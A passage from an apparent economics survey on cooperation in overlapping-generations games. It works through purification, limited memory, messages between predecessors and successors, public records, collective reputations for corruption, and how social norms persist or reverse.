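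These equilibria require a player like Dan to treat givers and refusers differently, and by exactly the right amount, although he gains nothing by doing so.

### A slight disturbance

Economists often defend randomized behaviour with an idea from Harsanyi (1973). Real people's payoffs always differ slightly from those in a model, in ways that others can't see. In the game of heads and tails, for example, a punisher might have a slight, changing private preference for one side. The punisher would then almost always strictly prefer one choice, but the offender still couldn't predict which. Purification tests whether a mixed equilibrium survives such small private disturbances.

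The transfer equilibria fail this test. Suppose each young person gets some private satisfaction or annoyance from giving, equally likely to be anything between −0.01 and 0.01. Dan now gives if this feeling and the extra support he expects from Eve are together worth more to him than what he gives up. Neither depends on what Carla did, so he gives with the same probability whether she gave or refused.

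Carla can foresee this. For giving to be worthwhile, it would have to raise her chance of support by about 58.5 percentage points, but it has no effect on that chance. A private satisfaction of 0.01 can't make up for the 0.41 she loses by giving, so she and everyone else refuse. Making the disturbances smaller doesn't help, because people with any strict preference ignore what their successors can't see. Much larger disturbances would lead some people to give for their own satisfaction, but those people would give regardless of the past.

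Bhaskar proves that with small disturbances, zero transfers are the only rationalizable outcome. An outcome is rationalizable if it can still occur after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about which of their remaining strategies the others will play. This result is stronger than showing that no equilibrium has transfers, because it doesn't assume that people predict one another's behaviour correctly.

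Allowing gifts of any size brings back an equilibrium without randomizing, but it is equally fragile. Suppose a young person who sees a gift of a, for any a up to 1, gives

(1 + a)/(3 − a),

and gives 1 after anything larger. A refusal then brings a gift of 1/3, a gift of 1/3 brings 1/2, and a gift of 1 brings another gift of 1. These are the steps of Prescott and Ríos-Rull's rising plan, but here the community can start at 1 and stay there. Someone who gives a consumes 3 − a when young and 4/(3 − a) when old, so every gift from 0 to 1 gives the same lifetime utility, ln 4.

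Whatever the predecessor gave, a person who cares even slightly more about youth than the formula specifies will give nothing, and one who cares slightly more about old age will give 1. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, report that small private shocks to this preference eliminate every equilibrium in which transfers depend on the past.

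They regard purification as an uncontroversial requirement, since every model leaves out some private information. Their requirement is also mild in one respect, because an equilibrium passes if it survives even one suitable kind of small disturbance. But they rely heavily on the assumption that the disturbances are unrelated to past events that no longer affect payoffs.

Suppose that, besides the private feelings between −0.01 and 0.01, young people get an extra 0.012 from giving to somebody who gave. An equilibrium with full transfers then exists again. In it, young people always give after a gift, and give with probability about 0.42 after a refusal. The taste for reciprocity is only about 3 per cent of what a young person gives up by giving, so it is too small to motivate a gift by itself. It only has to outweigh the private feelings when people are otherwise almost indifferent. Bhaskar's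 result is therefore convincing for people who, apart from these random feelings, care only about their own consumption, but much less so for people who even slightly prefer supporting a giver to supporting a refuser.

The disturbances must also be independent from one person to the next. If people were more generous in some periods than in others, Carla could use Ben's gift to help predict how generous Dan would be. She would then have a reason besides rewarding Ben to take his gift into account.

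### One player at a time

Bhaskar's result extends beyond pensions. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, finds that cooperation fails in some classes of games when newcomers can see only recent history. Bhaskar and his co-authors prove a general theorem for games in which memory is limited and only one player moves at a time. Under these conditions, it covers Samuelson's model, organizations run by a succession of managers, and legislatures whose members serve overlapping terms.

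Their theorem states that if memory is limited and payoffs are subject to small private disturbances, only Markov equilibria survive. In these equilibria, players respond only to whatever still affects payoffs. Past gifts no longer do, because the old have already consumed them, so nobody gives in the transfer game.

The proof generalizes the unravelling of memory. Suppose nobody can know about events more than K periods old, and a player does something in period t that soon stops affecting payoffs. The player who moves in period t + K may still know about it, but nobody who moves later will, so that player's payoffs don't depend on it. The disturbances give that player a strict preference among actions, so they ignore the event. The player who moves in period t + K − 1 can foresee this and ignores the event too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to period t + 1.

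The result holds even if one player lives for ever and remembers everything. Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new potential rival in every period. Suppose the store earns 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if the rival enters and the store accommodates it, and −1 if the rival enters and the store fights. The rival earns 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Each rival sees only what happened in the previous period.

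The store would like a reputation for fighting. If rivals entered only after seeing an accommodation, a sufficiently patient store would fight every entrant to keep the next one out. But a rival who foresaw a fight would stay out even after an accommodation, and the store would then have no reason to fight.

Randomizing can again keep rivals out. The store fights half the time, which makes rivals indifferent about entering. With a discount factor of 0.9, rivals can stay out after a fight or a period without entry, and enter with a probability of about 0.56 after an accommodation. This makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and no rival ever enters. With small private disturbances, however, rivals no longer respond to what the store did before. The store remembers all past play, but this doesn't help it because the rivals don't. It therefore always accommodates, and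 every rival enters.

The theorem also applies to players who could remember more but don't use that information. An earlier version of the work, *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, reaches the same conclusion by assuming that at most one player's strategy depends on events more than K periods old. So a community whose members all know its history may still be unable to cooperate if they act only on recent events.

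### Actions that stay in force

Markov equilibria can be cooperative. If an action continues to affect payoffs, others can respond to it without remembering anything. Bhaskar and colleagues mention a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players take turns choosing. For some payoffs, it has a cooperative Markov equilibrium in which players randomize to restore cooperation after it breaks down.

Suppose two families take turns, and each choice stays in force for two periods. Each member treats their successors' payoffs as a continuation of their own, with a discount factor of 0.9. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, but a lone defector now gets 4 and the exploited cooperator −1. The families can follow a rule in which whoever moves next cooperates if the other family is cooperating, and otherwise cooperates with a probability of about 0.51.

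| What the other family is doing | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 30 | 29 |
| Defecting | 26 | 26 |

Families randomize only when the other is defecting. The payoffs then differ from those of facing a cooperator, so small disturbances don't force families to behave the same way in both situations. Bhaskar and colleagues show that for almost all payoffs, stationary Markov equilibria of such games survive small disturbances. With the usual payoffs of 5 and 0, however, this rule fails, because defecting against a cooperator would be worth 31 and cooperating only 30.

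### Partners who choose at the same time

The unravelling argument can fail when two players move at the same time. Each may respond to a past event simply because the other is about to.

Two-period lives are too short for this to help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ben and Carla choose at the same time, but Ben is old and will defect whatever has happened. Only the young player's choice can depend on the past, so the game unravels in the same way as the pension. The result changes with longer lives, because both partners then have something to lose.

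In the earlier twenty-period example, partners cooperate until the old player's last period, when only the old player defects, and any other defection ends cooperation for good. Newcomers need to know very little of the history to keep this agreement going. They can look at just the two periods before their arrival and cooperate if they see that

- both players cooperated in the first of these periods;
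- only the retiring player defected in the second.

A newcomer who sees anything else defects. The older partner bases their choice on the same two periods, and both partners see everything that happens during their overlap. If either defects early in the overlap, both defect for the rest of it, so the next newcomer will see that the agreement has broken down.

Checking only one period would not be enough. After a breakdown, the young player could cooperate alone in the last period of the overlap, and the newcomer would think the agreement had held. The young player would lose 1 by doing this but enjoy cooperation in old age. With two periods to check, no player can make the agreement appear to have held by acting alone, because both must cooperate in the first period.

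Nobody gains from breaking this agreement if the discount factor is at least about 0.67, the same threshold as when newcomers know everything. Above that threshold, players have a strict preference at every point, so small enough disturbances don't change their behaviour. A newcomer has a reason to respond to the past, since it determines whether the older partner will cooperate now. Eve has no such reason in the transfer game, because she is the only person making a choice.

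In 2011, Mailath and Olszewski proved a folk theorem for repeated games with simultaneous moves, using strategies that depend on only a limited part of the past and survive purification. Short memories therefore do not always destroy cooperation, which is consistent with Yoon's restriction to certain classes of games.

The order of moves can therefore decide the outcome. If one partner in the twenty-period game saw the other's choice before making their own, the theorem for sequential games would apply, and both would always defect. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that important decisions rarely happen at exactly the same instant, and that a model with simultaneous moves describes people who act without knowing what the others have chosen. They think firms' decisions to invest, or to enter or leave a market, are often sequential, while everyday competition over products may be closer to simultaneous.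 A team's moves count as sequential if members see one another's work before deciding how much to do themselves.

### When less information helps

Cooperation can also avoid unravelling in the transfer game if newcomers learn less. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in which each player sees only the total of the previous two contributions. In the pension, Dan would know how many of the last two people gave, but not which ones.

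Suppose young people give only if they learn of two gifts. When Dan could see each choice separately, this rule failed because he wanted to give if Ben had refused and Carla had given. Now he learns only that one of them gave. Compared with refusing, giving leaves Dan better off by 0.29 if Ben refused, but worse off by 0.41 if Carla did, because Eve will then refuse him anyway. He therefore refuses if he thinks there is at least a 42 per cent chance that Carla refused.

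He has good reason to think so. Carla could have been the only person to break the rule. If Ben had refused, Carla would have learned of one gift at most, and the rule would have required her to refuse as well, so her gift would have been a further violation.

This equilibrium doesn't involve randomizing, and it survives small disturbances, but a single refusal ends transfers permanently because nobody will learn of two gifts again. Still, it shows that the unravelling depends on how people forget. Ben's refusal dropped out of view all at once when Dan saw separate choices. If Dan sees only a total, each generation's response changes what the next one learns, so an old refusal can go on affecting behaviour after nobody can identify it.

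A public label, like the one that would support Hammond's rule, can have the same effect. Bhaskar suggests that money may help a community overcome its short memory in a similar way. Records are less reliable if people can change them. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies players who meet anonymous partners at random and can add or remove entries in their own records. Pei finds that sufficiently long-lived players almost never cooperate.

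## Messages, records and concern for successors in place of memory

Newcomers to an organization can ask about the past from someone who saw it, often the person they are replacing. Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, studied games between organizations whose members learn about earlier events only from their predecessors. Each member has the same preferences and choices as their predecessor, and no two members are assumed to enter at the same time. Predecessors' messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can verify them.

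### What a departing player will say

In the twenty-period Prisoner's Dilemma, newcomers could keep cooperation going if they saw just the last two periods before their arrival. If Carla, who replaces Ann, sees nothing of earlier play, she can't respond to what Ben did to Ann. Neither Ann nor Ben then has anything to lose by defecting in Ann's last period, so their overlap unravels like any ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody ever cooperates. As Lagunoff and Matsui note, the folk theorem fails in many games when newcomers have no memory of earlier play.

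Now suppose Ann can speak privately to Carla before leaving. Ann is supposed to warn Carla if the agreement has broken down and otherwise say nothing. If Carla is warned, she defects from the start. Ann earns nothing after she leaves, so she is willing to tell the truth. If she does, cooperation is an equilibrium again.

But Ann is equally willing to lie. If the time or trouble of sending a warning lowers her payoff by even 0.01, she will say nothing, leaving Carla in the same position as without messages. Truthful cheap talk from a selfish predecessor depends on indifference, as Bhaskar's randomized pensions did.

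Ann has a reason to warn Carla if she cares about her even a little. After cooperation breaks down, Ben will defect. If no one warns Carla, she will cooperate in her first period and get 0 instead of 1. Ignoring discounting, Ann will give up 0.01 to warn her if she puts more than 1 per cent as much weight on Carla's payoffs as on her own. Ann has no wish to give a false warning, because that would end cooperation and leave Carla with 24 over her life instead of 59.

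Lagunoff and Matsui find that when communication lowers payoffs, a folk theorem holds only if members care about their successors to some degree. Their main theorem requires either that this loss be small enough or that members care enough about their successors. It also assumes that messages are public, so the other organizations receive them too.

Public messages create a new difficulty. Suppose Ben hears what Ann says, and he and Carla both act on it. If Ann announces after a breakdown that the agreement has held, Ben and Carla will cooperate, and Carla will get 59 instead of the 20 she would get from constant defection. Ann will therefore make this announcement if she cares about Carla at all. Ben can foresee this, so he defects in Ann's last period without fear of punishment, and the agreement unravels from there. If Ann were selfish and messages were free, she would be willing to report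 him.

Lagunoff and Matsui warn that altruism may destroy cooperation in this way unless the community uses a special form of sanction. The sanction has to remove the advantage Ann's organization would gain from hiding an offence. In their equilibria, punishment sometimes comes long after both the offender and the victim have left.

A predecessor might instead stay on after handing over the decisions. Kobayashi (2007), in *Folk Theorems for Infinitely Repeated Games Played by Organizations with Short-Lived Members*, considers organizations whose members make the decisions in the first half of their lives, then privately brief a newcomer and stay on for the second half. Kobayashi proves that folk theorems hold and that such organizations can use essentially the same strategies as Fudenberg and Maskin's permanent players. Unlike Ann on her last day, an adviser with half a career left has a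 stake in the newcomer's decisions.

### Families that act like one long-lived player

A player with dynastic preferences values successors' payoffs as a continuation of the player's own. In *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (2006), Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff suggest that firms, political parties and feuding families may have such preferences. For these players, the discount factor δ measures concern for successors instead of patience.

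If everyone knows the past, dynasties behave exactly like permanent players, so their threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is again 1/2. This is true even if every player lives for one period and all of them leave at once. Concern for successors then sustains cooperation, as staggered retirement did in earlier examples.

Anderlini and colleagues keep these one-period lives, but each player's only information about the past is a private message from their own predecessor. They look for sequential equilibria, in which every choice is the best one given the player's beliefs. After a surprise, everyone's beliefs must follow from the same assumptions about how likely each possible mistake is.

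Private messages can replace memory completely. Suppose everyone reports truthfully and believes that the other families have heard the same report. If a mother tells her daughter that there have been a thousand offences, either they happened or the mother has sent the wrong message. The daughter believes the report and acts on it if the players all assume that wrong messages are much rarer than wrong actions. Anderlini and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game between permanent players can be reproduced this way, whatever the discount factor.

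### How a family can end up below its minmax

Other beliefs about mistakes support much worse outcomes. With three or more families and δ close to 1, Anderlini and colleagues show that under mild conditions almost every feasible payoff is an equilibrium payoff, including payoffs below the minmax. A permanent player would never accept less than the minmax, but when δ is 0.99, each member of a dynasty directly controls only 1 per cent of the family's payoff and depends on descendants for the rest.

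The earlier team of three illustrates this. Working takes 5 from a member's payoff and adds 2 to everyone's. Anyone can secure at least 0 by never working, so the minmax payoff is 0. Now suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each start a family that sends one member to the team per period. A public coin toss determines who should work.

- After heads, all three work and get 1 each.
- After tails, Ann's family works alone and gets −3, while the others get 2 each.

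Ann's family averages −1, though it could get at least 0 by staying at home. If it shirks after tails, nobody will ever work after heads again, but the family must still work after tails, so its average falls to −1.5. Shirking after heads brings the same punishment temporarily, with a 4 per cent chance that cooperation resumes at the end of each period, including the period of the offence. With δ at 0.99, Ann would gain 3 by shirking after tails but lose about 50 through her descendants' lower payoffs, so she works.

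Once the permanent punishment has begun, however, her descendants have nothing more to lose. They go on working after tails because they aren't sure it has begun. Ann's daughter hears that it has, but Ann may have sent the wrong message while the other families were still cooperating. The table shows what the daughter would gain or lose by shirking, including the effects on her descendants.

| Coin | Others are still cooperating | Punishment is permanent |
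|---|---|---|
| Heads | Loses 6.6 | Gains 3 |
| Tails | Loses 40 | Gains 3 |

She assigns probability p to the first possibility. She shirks after heads if p is below about 0.31 and works after tails if p is above about 0.07. If p is 0.2, she does both, as the plan requires.

If the coin lands heads, she sees both other families shirk and realizes the punishment is permanent. She would now like her daughter to stop working altogether, but no message will achieve this, because each one leaves her daughter thinking there may be cooperation to lose. The best she can do is repeat the warning, which at least keeps her daughter from working after heads. Her daughter then starts with p at 0.2 again.

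Wrong messages can be arbitrarily rare in this example. The result depends on how rare they are relative to the offences that would start a permanent punishment, because a daughter who receives a warning has to judge whether a wrong message or an offence caused it, when neither was supposed to happen.

With four or more families, a family being punished can be completely deceived about it. In another construction by Anderlini and colleagues, ordinary play occasionally includes a harmless phase in which one family receives a special message, and a family being punished receives the same message. Punishment never occurs when everyone follows the plan, so a family that receives the message is certain that it is in the harmless phase. Anderlini and colleagues state in the published version that the result covers every game with at least four players in which the usual folk theorem yields a full-dimensional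 set of payoffs.

### When generations agree

Anderlini and colleagues trace these outcomes to a failure of what they call inter-generational agreement. The condition has two parts:

- During a period, players do not change their minds about what the other families heard from their predecessors. They treat an unexpected action as a new offence, not as a sign that their own message was wrong.
- Players' final beliefs about what the other families' successors will hear are also the initial beliefs of their own successors.

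Ann's daughter violates the first part when she sees the others shirk and realizes the punishment is permanent, and the second when her own daughter begins with the old doubt.

If agreement holds, each generation inherits the founders' correct beliefs and an accurate account of every action since. Every player then chooses as a permanent player with a full memory would, and so rejects any plan that gives the family less than its minmax payoff. Conversely, any equilibrium outcome that permanent players can reach can also be supported with agreement. Permanent players therefore cannot reach a payoff exactly when every equilibrium that supports it violates agreement.

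An obvious objection is that Ann's daughter could explain the situation in plain words. Anderlini and colleagues reply that Ann's granddaughter would still have to judge whether a mistaken message was more likely than a mistaken action, and would have no more reason to trust the new words than the old ones. They concede that whether to rule out such beliefs is "largely a matter of intuitive appeal". The objection has some force, because mother and daughter have identical interests and only an accident could make the message false. If they could repeat the message or discuss it, the doubt would probably disappear. The bad equilibria are more plausible where a handover is a single brief message.

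Private messages can also make everyone better off, because a community that can hold an offending family below its minmax payoff can deter defection with a harsher threat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the community could use messages to hold the offender's family to 0.5 per period instead of 1, the threshold for δ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.44. Anderlini and colleagues report examples in which private messages support payoffs that are better for everyone than the best that permanent players with the same δ could sustain.

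Public messages can support the ordinary folk theorem. According to Anderlini and colleagues, Anderlini and Lagunoff showed this in 2005 for three or more families whose members all report to the whole next generation at the same time. A single liar then contradicts at least two truthful reports. But if families also talk privately, the worse equilibria remain, because everyone may ignore the others' public messages.

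Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, in *Social Memory Evidence and Conflict*, find that near-constant war can still be an equilibrium when players have physical evidence of the past as well as private messages. Less precise information about current decisions may help to prevent such wars.

### A public mark for those who betray a cooperator

A community can also attach a record to a player. In the two-period model by Li and Lukyanov, a young player who defects against a cooperating elder carries a public mark into old age, and the next young partner can see it. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator loses a privately known amount ℓ, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

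A fraction π of players are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone who has no mark. The rest are strategic and always defect when old. Defecting on a defector leaves no mark, so a young player who defects risks a mark only if the elder may be honest. Honest players are therefore essential to cooperation. In the bargain between Ben and Carla, by contrast, the young had to cooperate with a defecting elder.

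Let P be the probability that an unmarked old player meets a young partner who cooperates. With no discounting, a strategic young player who meets an unmarked old player compares these payoffs.

| Elder | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (probability π) | 1 + bP | b |
| Strategic (probability 1 − π) | −ℓ + bP | bP |

The young player therefore cooperates if

π(1 + bP − b) ≥ (1 − π)ℓ.

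The players who cooperate are those who have little to lose from being exploited. P in turn depends on how many players cooperate, so expectations can reinforce themselves.

When b is 1.5, each value of π has only one equilibrium. No strategic young player cooperates if fewer than a third of players are honest, and all of them do if more than half are. Between these values, cooperation rises with the share of honest players.

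When b is 3 and between one half and two thirds of players are honest, the game has three equilibria. If 60 per cent are honest, for instance, the share of strategic young players who cooperate can be 0, 37.5 or 100 per cent. Li and Lukyanov conclude that having more honest players can reduce cooperation in this range, because players may switch from the cooperative equilibrium to the one in which all strategic players defect.

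This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since the model gives no reason why more honesty would cause such a switch. When the honest share rises from 55 to 60 per cent, the share of strategic young players who cooperate in the middle equilibrium does fall, as described, from about 66 to 37.5 per cent. But the middle equilibrium is a tipping point. If players expect slightly more cooperation than at that point, even more of them want to cooperate, and expectations can rise until everyone cooperates. A lower tipping point therefore makes full cooperation easier to reach.

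Li and Lukyanov also ask whether it would help to clear marks at random. If a mark disappears with probability α before old age, an offender against an honest elder has a chance of exploiting somebody again. The condition for cooperating becomes

π(1 + (1 − α)bP − b) ≥ (1 − π)ℓ,

which is harder to meet. With b at 3 and 60 per cent honest players, clearing one mark in ten raises the tipping point from 37.5 to about 92 per cent. If the community clears more than about 11 per cent of marks, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which all strategic players defect.

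In Li and Lukyanov's model, clearing marks increases cooperation only in the middle equilibrium, though they state that it never does so in any. That increase doesn't help, because it means players must already expect almost everyone to cooperate before full cooperation becomes attainable. Their result also depends on marks being perfectly accurate, which leaves no mistakes for forgiveness to correct. Forgiveness may be more useful where accidents or false accusations are common.

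### Whom newcomers have to trust

These substitutes for memory place trust in different people, which affects what they can support.

| Source of information | Whom newcomers rely on | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish predecessor | Someone with no stake in the truth | Cooperation, if messages are free |
| A predecessor who cares about them (Lagunoff and Matsui) | Someone who may hide offences for their benefit | A folk theorem, with suitable sanctions |
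| A predecessor who stays on (Kobayashi) | A colleague who remains in the organization | A folk theorem |
| Private messages within dynasties (Anderlini and colleagues) | A relative with the same interests, who may make mistakes | Almost any payoff, including some below the minmax |
| Simultaneous public reports to the next generation | The majority of those reporting | Payoffs above the minmax |
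| A public mark (Li and Lukyanov) | Whoever keeps the record | Cooperation by the young, if enough players are honest |

A predecessor's loyalty to a newcomer can conflict with the community's need to punish offenders, as when Ann preferred to hide Ben's defection. A public record avoids this conflict if its keeper gains nothing by protecting either side.

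## Models of how norms persist and reverse across generations

Folk theorems don't determine which of many equilibria a community will be in. Economists sometimes call each equilibrium a different social norm, but Acemoglu and Jackson object in *How cooperation evolves* that this doesn't explain why some societies have a norm of trust or how others could acquire one.

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, points out that in earlier models, including Cremer's theory of organizations and the sale of social contracts, the same equilibria are available at every date, whatever has happened before. A community can therefore start again as soon as everyone expects it to. In Tirole's own model, this isn't always possible, because past conduct affects what people can reasonably believe about those they deal with now.

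### How corruption outlasts the corrupt

In Tirole's model, officials leave at random and newcomers replace them. Each period, an official meets a new client, who can offer either an important task, which goes badly wrong if the official cheats, or a safer but less valuable one. Some officials are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of reputation.

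Clients sometimes discover that an official has cheated before, but they often don't. A clean record may therefore belong to an honest official or to a cheat who wasn't caught, so clients judge it by how corrupt officials are in general. They would have no need to do this if they knew everything the official had done. Officials still have reputations to protect because clients can learn something about their pasts.

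The following example uses Tirole's model with invented numbers. Suppose 40 per cent of officials are honest, 10 per cent always cheat and 50 per cent are opportunists. A tenth of all officials leave each year. If an official has ever cheated, each client has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. Clients offer the important task only to officials they are at least 85 per cent sure will behave honestly. The important task is worth 10 more to an official than the safe one, and cheating brings in 3 a year.

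Officials can expect to serve for ten years, including the current one, so an opportunist who always cheats gains 30. In one equilibrium, clients trust clean records, and a cheater loses an average of 5 a year from the following year on, or 45 in total. Opportunists therefore stay honest, and an official with a clean record behaves honestly 94 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, all opportunists cheat, and an official with a clean record behaves honestly only 55 per cent of the time. Clients then never offer the important task, so opportunists have nothing to lose by cheating.

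Suppose the community starts in the honest equilibrium, but an exceptional temptation leads every opportunist to cheat in year 0. The temptation then disappears, but these opportunists continue to cheat, because their records are already stained and Tirole assumes that further offences don't make discovery more likely.

Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but clients can't tell how long an official has served. Even if every new opportunist behaves honestly, clients cannot be 85 per cent sure of an official with a clean record until year 12, when enough of the guilty have left. An opportunist who joins in year 1 has a 31 per cent chance of still serving then. The expected loss from cheating is therefore about 16, compared with a gain of 30, so the newcomer cheats.

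All the opportunists who joined before year 2 are now corrupt. Clients could not trust the opportunists who join in year 2 until year 13 at the earliest, so these newcomers cheat too, and so does every later cohort. The temptation that started the corruption lasted only a year, but corruption is as common as ever after fifty years, when about one in 200 of the officials from year 0 is left, and after a century, when there are practically none.

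This persistence depends on clients not knowing when officials joined. If clients knew, they could trust the cohorts that arrived after year 0, and those cohorts would have a reason to stay honest.

### Why a short campaign fails

Suppose a government campaign makes cheating unprofitable for some years and then ends. Opportunists who joined during the campaign have clean records, but many older officials have tainted ones and will go back to cheating. Cheating is still worth 30 to the newcomers, so they will stay honest only if they expect clients to trust them soon enough.

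| Length of campaign | Further years before clients can trust clean records | Expected loss from cheating | What newcomers do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 17.4 | Cheat |
| 4 years | 7 | 23.9 | Cheat |
| 6 years | 5 | 29.5 | Cheat |
| 7 years | 4 | 32.8 | Can stay honest |

A seven-year campaign makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. If clients expect opportunists to cheat as soon as the campaign ends, they won't trust clean records, and opportunists will then have no reason to keep theirs clean. The government therefore has to change clients' expectations as well as outlast the old officials.

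A one-year campaign cannot always undo the damage from a one-year lapse. Tirole thinks this may explain why short crackdowns often achieve little, but says he has only an example and no general proof that corruption rises faster than it falls. The published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a group to rebuild its reputation.

Replacing everyone at once would be faster. In the example, 90 per cent of an entirely new staff would be honest or opportunistic, so clients could trust them immediately. Tirole discusses this remedy for firms whose customers know the quality of the brand but not which worker made the product. A firm that has lost its reputation through lax management may never recover if it relies on resignations and on dismissing workers it catches being dishonest. It may have to dismiss all its workers, including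 the honest ones.

Better records would also help, but in the example the corrupt equilibrium would not disappear until clients had a 98 per cent chance of discovering past cheating.

Good records can have the opposite effect when officials demand bribes for doing their jobs. In Tirole's model of extortion, an official who once provides a service without a bribe seems willing to do so again, and firms that learn of it stop offering bribes. Opportunistic officials therefore want a reputation for refusing to work without a bribe. If firms know too little about the past, officials have no reputation to protect and the extortion equilibrium disappears. If firms know too much, the equilibrium without extortion can disappear instead, because an official who has never worked without a bribe is then likely to be the type who never will.

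### How history shapes the reading of new evidence

In Tirole's model, guilty officials stay in place for years, but Acemoglu and Jackson (2015) show in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* that a bad norm can persist even if each player meets only the previous player and the next one. Each player chooses one action on entering and uses it with both. Two partners who cooperate get 1 each, a player who cooperates alone takes a loss, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 0 whatever the partner does. This is a coordination game, not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players want to cooperate if they are confident enough that others will.

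Players see only a noisy signal of what their predecessor did. A few players always cooperate or always defect, so nobody can be certain how another player will act. Occasionally a player is prominent, meaning all later players see that player's action perfectly.

Suppose 10 per cent of players always cooperate and 10 per cent always defect. Suppose also that the best signal is three times as likely after cooperation as after defection, and the worst is three times as likely after defection as after cooperation. Players care equally about both partners, and someone who cooperates alone loses 2. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the average of the two partners' probabilities of cooperating is at least 67 per cent.

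Compare two communities that differ only in what their last prominent player did.

- After a prominent cooperator, players expect 90 per cent of others to cooperate. The worst possible signal lowers their estimate for their predecessor to 75 per cent. The average for both partners is then 82.5 per cent, so they still cooperate.
- After a prominent defector, ordinary players expect only 10 per cent of others to cooperate. The best possible signal raises their estimate for their predecessor to 25 per cent. Even if the successor were 90 per cent likely to cooperate, the average would be only 57.5 per cent, so they defect.

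The first community discounts bad news as noise, and the second discounts good news. Either norm can last for many generations if prominent players are rare.

Acemoglu and Jackson focus on the equilibrium with the most cooperation, so the question of which equilibrium a community will choose partly remains. In the example, the bad norm is the only possible outcome after a prominent defector, but a prominent cooperator can be followed by either the good norm or, if everyone expects it, an immediate collapse of cooperation.

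### Drift away from a prominent example

A prominent player's influence doesn't always last. Suppose players care only about what their predecessor did, and a lone cooperator loses 4, so players cooperate only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that their predecessor did. The first player after a prominent cooperator knows what happened and cooperates, unless they are a type who always defects. The second has to consider that the first may have been that type, and defects after a sufficiently bad signal. The third also has to consider that the second may have received such a signal.

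If the probability of a signal changes linearly from the best signal to the worst, the probability of cooperation falls from 90 per cent to 84, 67, 26 and 10 per cent over five generations. Acemoglu and Jackson call this pattern reversion. Players who also care about their successors have a second reason to stop cooperating, because they expect successors to misread their cooperation more often as time passes.

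Reversion can also improve a bad norm. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the loss from being the only one to cooperate. It covers the case where players again care equally about both partners and prominent players are very rare.

| Loss from cooperating alone | Confidence needed | After a prominent cooperator | After a prominent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | Cooperation lasts | Only those who always cooperate do so |
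| 1.2 | 55% | Cooperation lasts | A new prominent player may restore cooperation |
| 1 | 50% | Cooperation lasts | Cooperation recovers from 10% to 42% and then 90% |

When the loss is 1, cooperation returns with time alone. The second player after the defector cooperates unless the signal is unfavourable, which makes the third player confident enough to cooperate after any signal.

### What a prominent player can change

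When the loss is 1.2, ordinary players keep defecting, because if one of them cooperated, the successor would probably dismiss the signal as noise and defect. If a prominent player cooperates, the successor sees it and knows that everyone afterwards will see it too, which makes the successor 90 per cent likely to cooperate. The prominent player therefore needs to be only 19 per cent sure that the predecessor cooperated, and a good signal can provide that much confidence.

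Acemoglu and Jackson find that players are at least as willing to cooperate when all later generations will see their action as when only their successor will. If only the successor sees a player cooperate, the player after that might misread the successor's own cooperation. It can even help if the successor sees only a noisy signal and everyone afterwards learns the truth, because the successor then has more reason to expect cooperation from the next player.

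Acemoglu and Jackson's main illustration is Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey when he presented the team with the World Cup trophy in 1995, though the team had long been a symbol of apartheid. The example fits the model because millions of people saw the gesture and knew that others had seen it. But Acemoglu and Jackson do not test whether it changed how people behaved. In their model, when the loss from cooperating alone is too large, such as 2, even a prominent player defects after a prominent defector, unless they are one of the players who always cooperate.

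Players might also give up some of their payoff to become prominent. Acemoglu and Jackson note that this could delay a reversal, since each generation may leave that sacrifice to the next.

### Conflict that loses its meaning

A bad norm can also end without a prominent player, because evidence of hostility becomes less informative. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns acting, with a new player each turn. The player responds to the other group's last move and then makes a new move, to which the other group's next player will respond. Players know nothing about the past except whether the last move looked friendly.

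Suppose the lone defector's payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example is lowered from 5 to 2, so that players want to match each other. Each group has a 20 per cent chance of being permanently hostile, and players mistake 2 per cent of friendly moves for hostile ones but never the reverse. A peaceful player is then willing to make a friendly move if the chance that the other group is hostile is at most 66 per cent.

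| Period in which a player sees a hostile move | Chance that the other group is permanently hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 7 | 65% |

In period 1, an apparently hostile move comes either from a hostile group or from a mistake made a moment ago. The player therefore retaliates, and the other group, if it is peaceful, retaliates in turn because it doesn't know that a mistake started the conflict. By period 7, there have been seven chances for a mistake to start a conflict this way, so conflict has become weak evidence of hostility and the player tries a friendly move. If the other group is peaceful and doesn't misread this move, the conflict ends.

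After period 7, the calculation starts again, and any later conflict between peaceful groups lasts until period 14 at most. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the equilibrium is unique, except in a borderline case where a player is indifferent.

The regular timing depends on players knowing the date. If they don't, they respond to conflict by making a friendly move with a constant probability (about 14 per cent in the example), so conflicts still end, but at unpredictable times.

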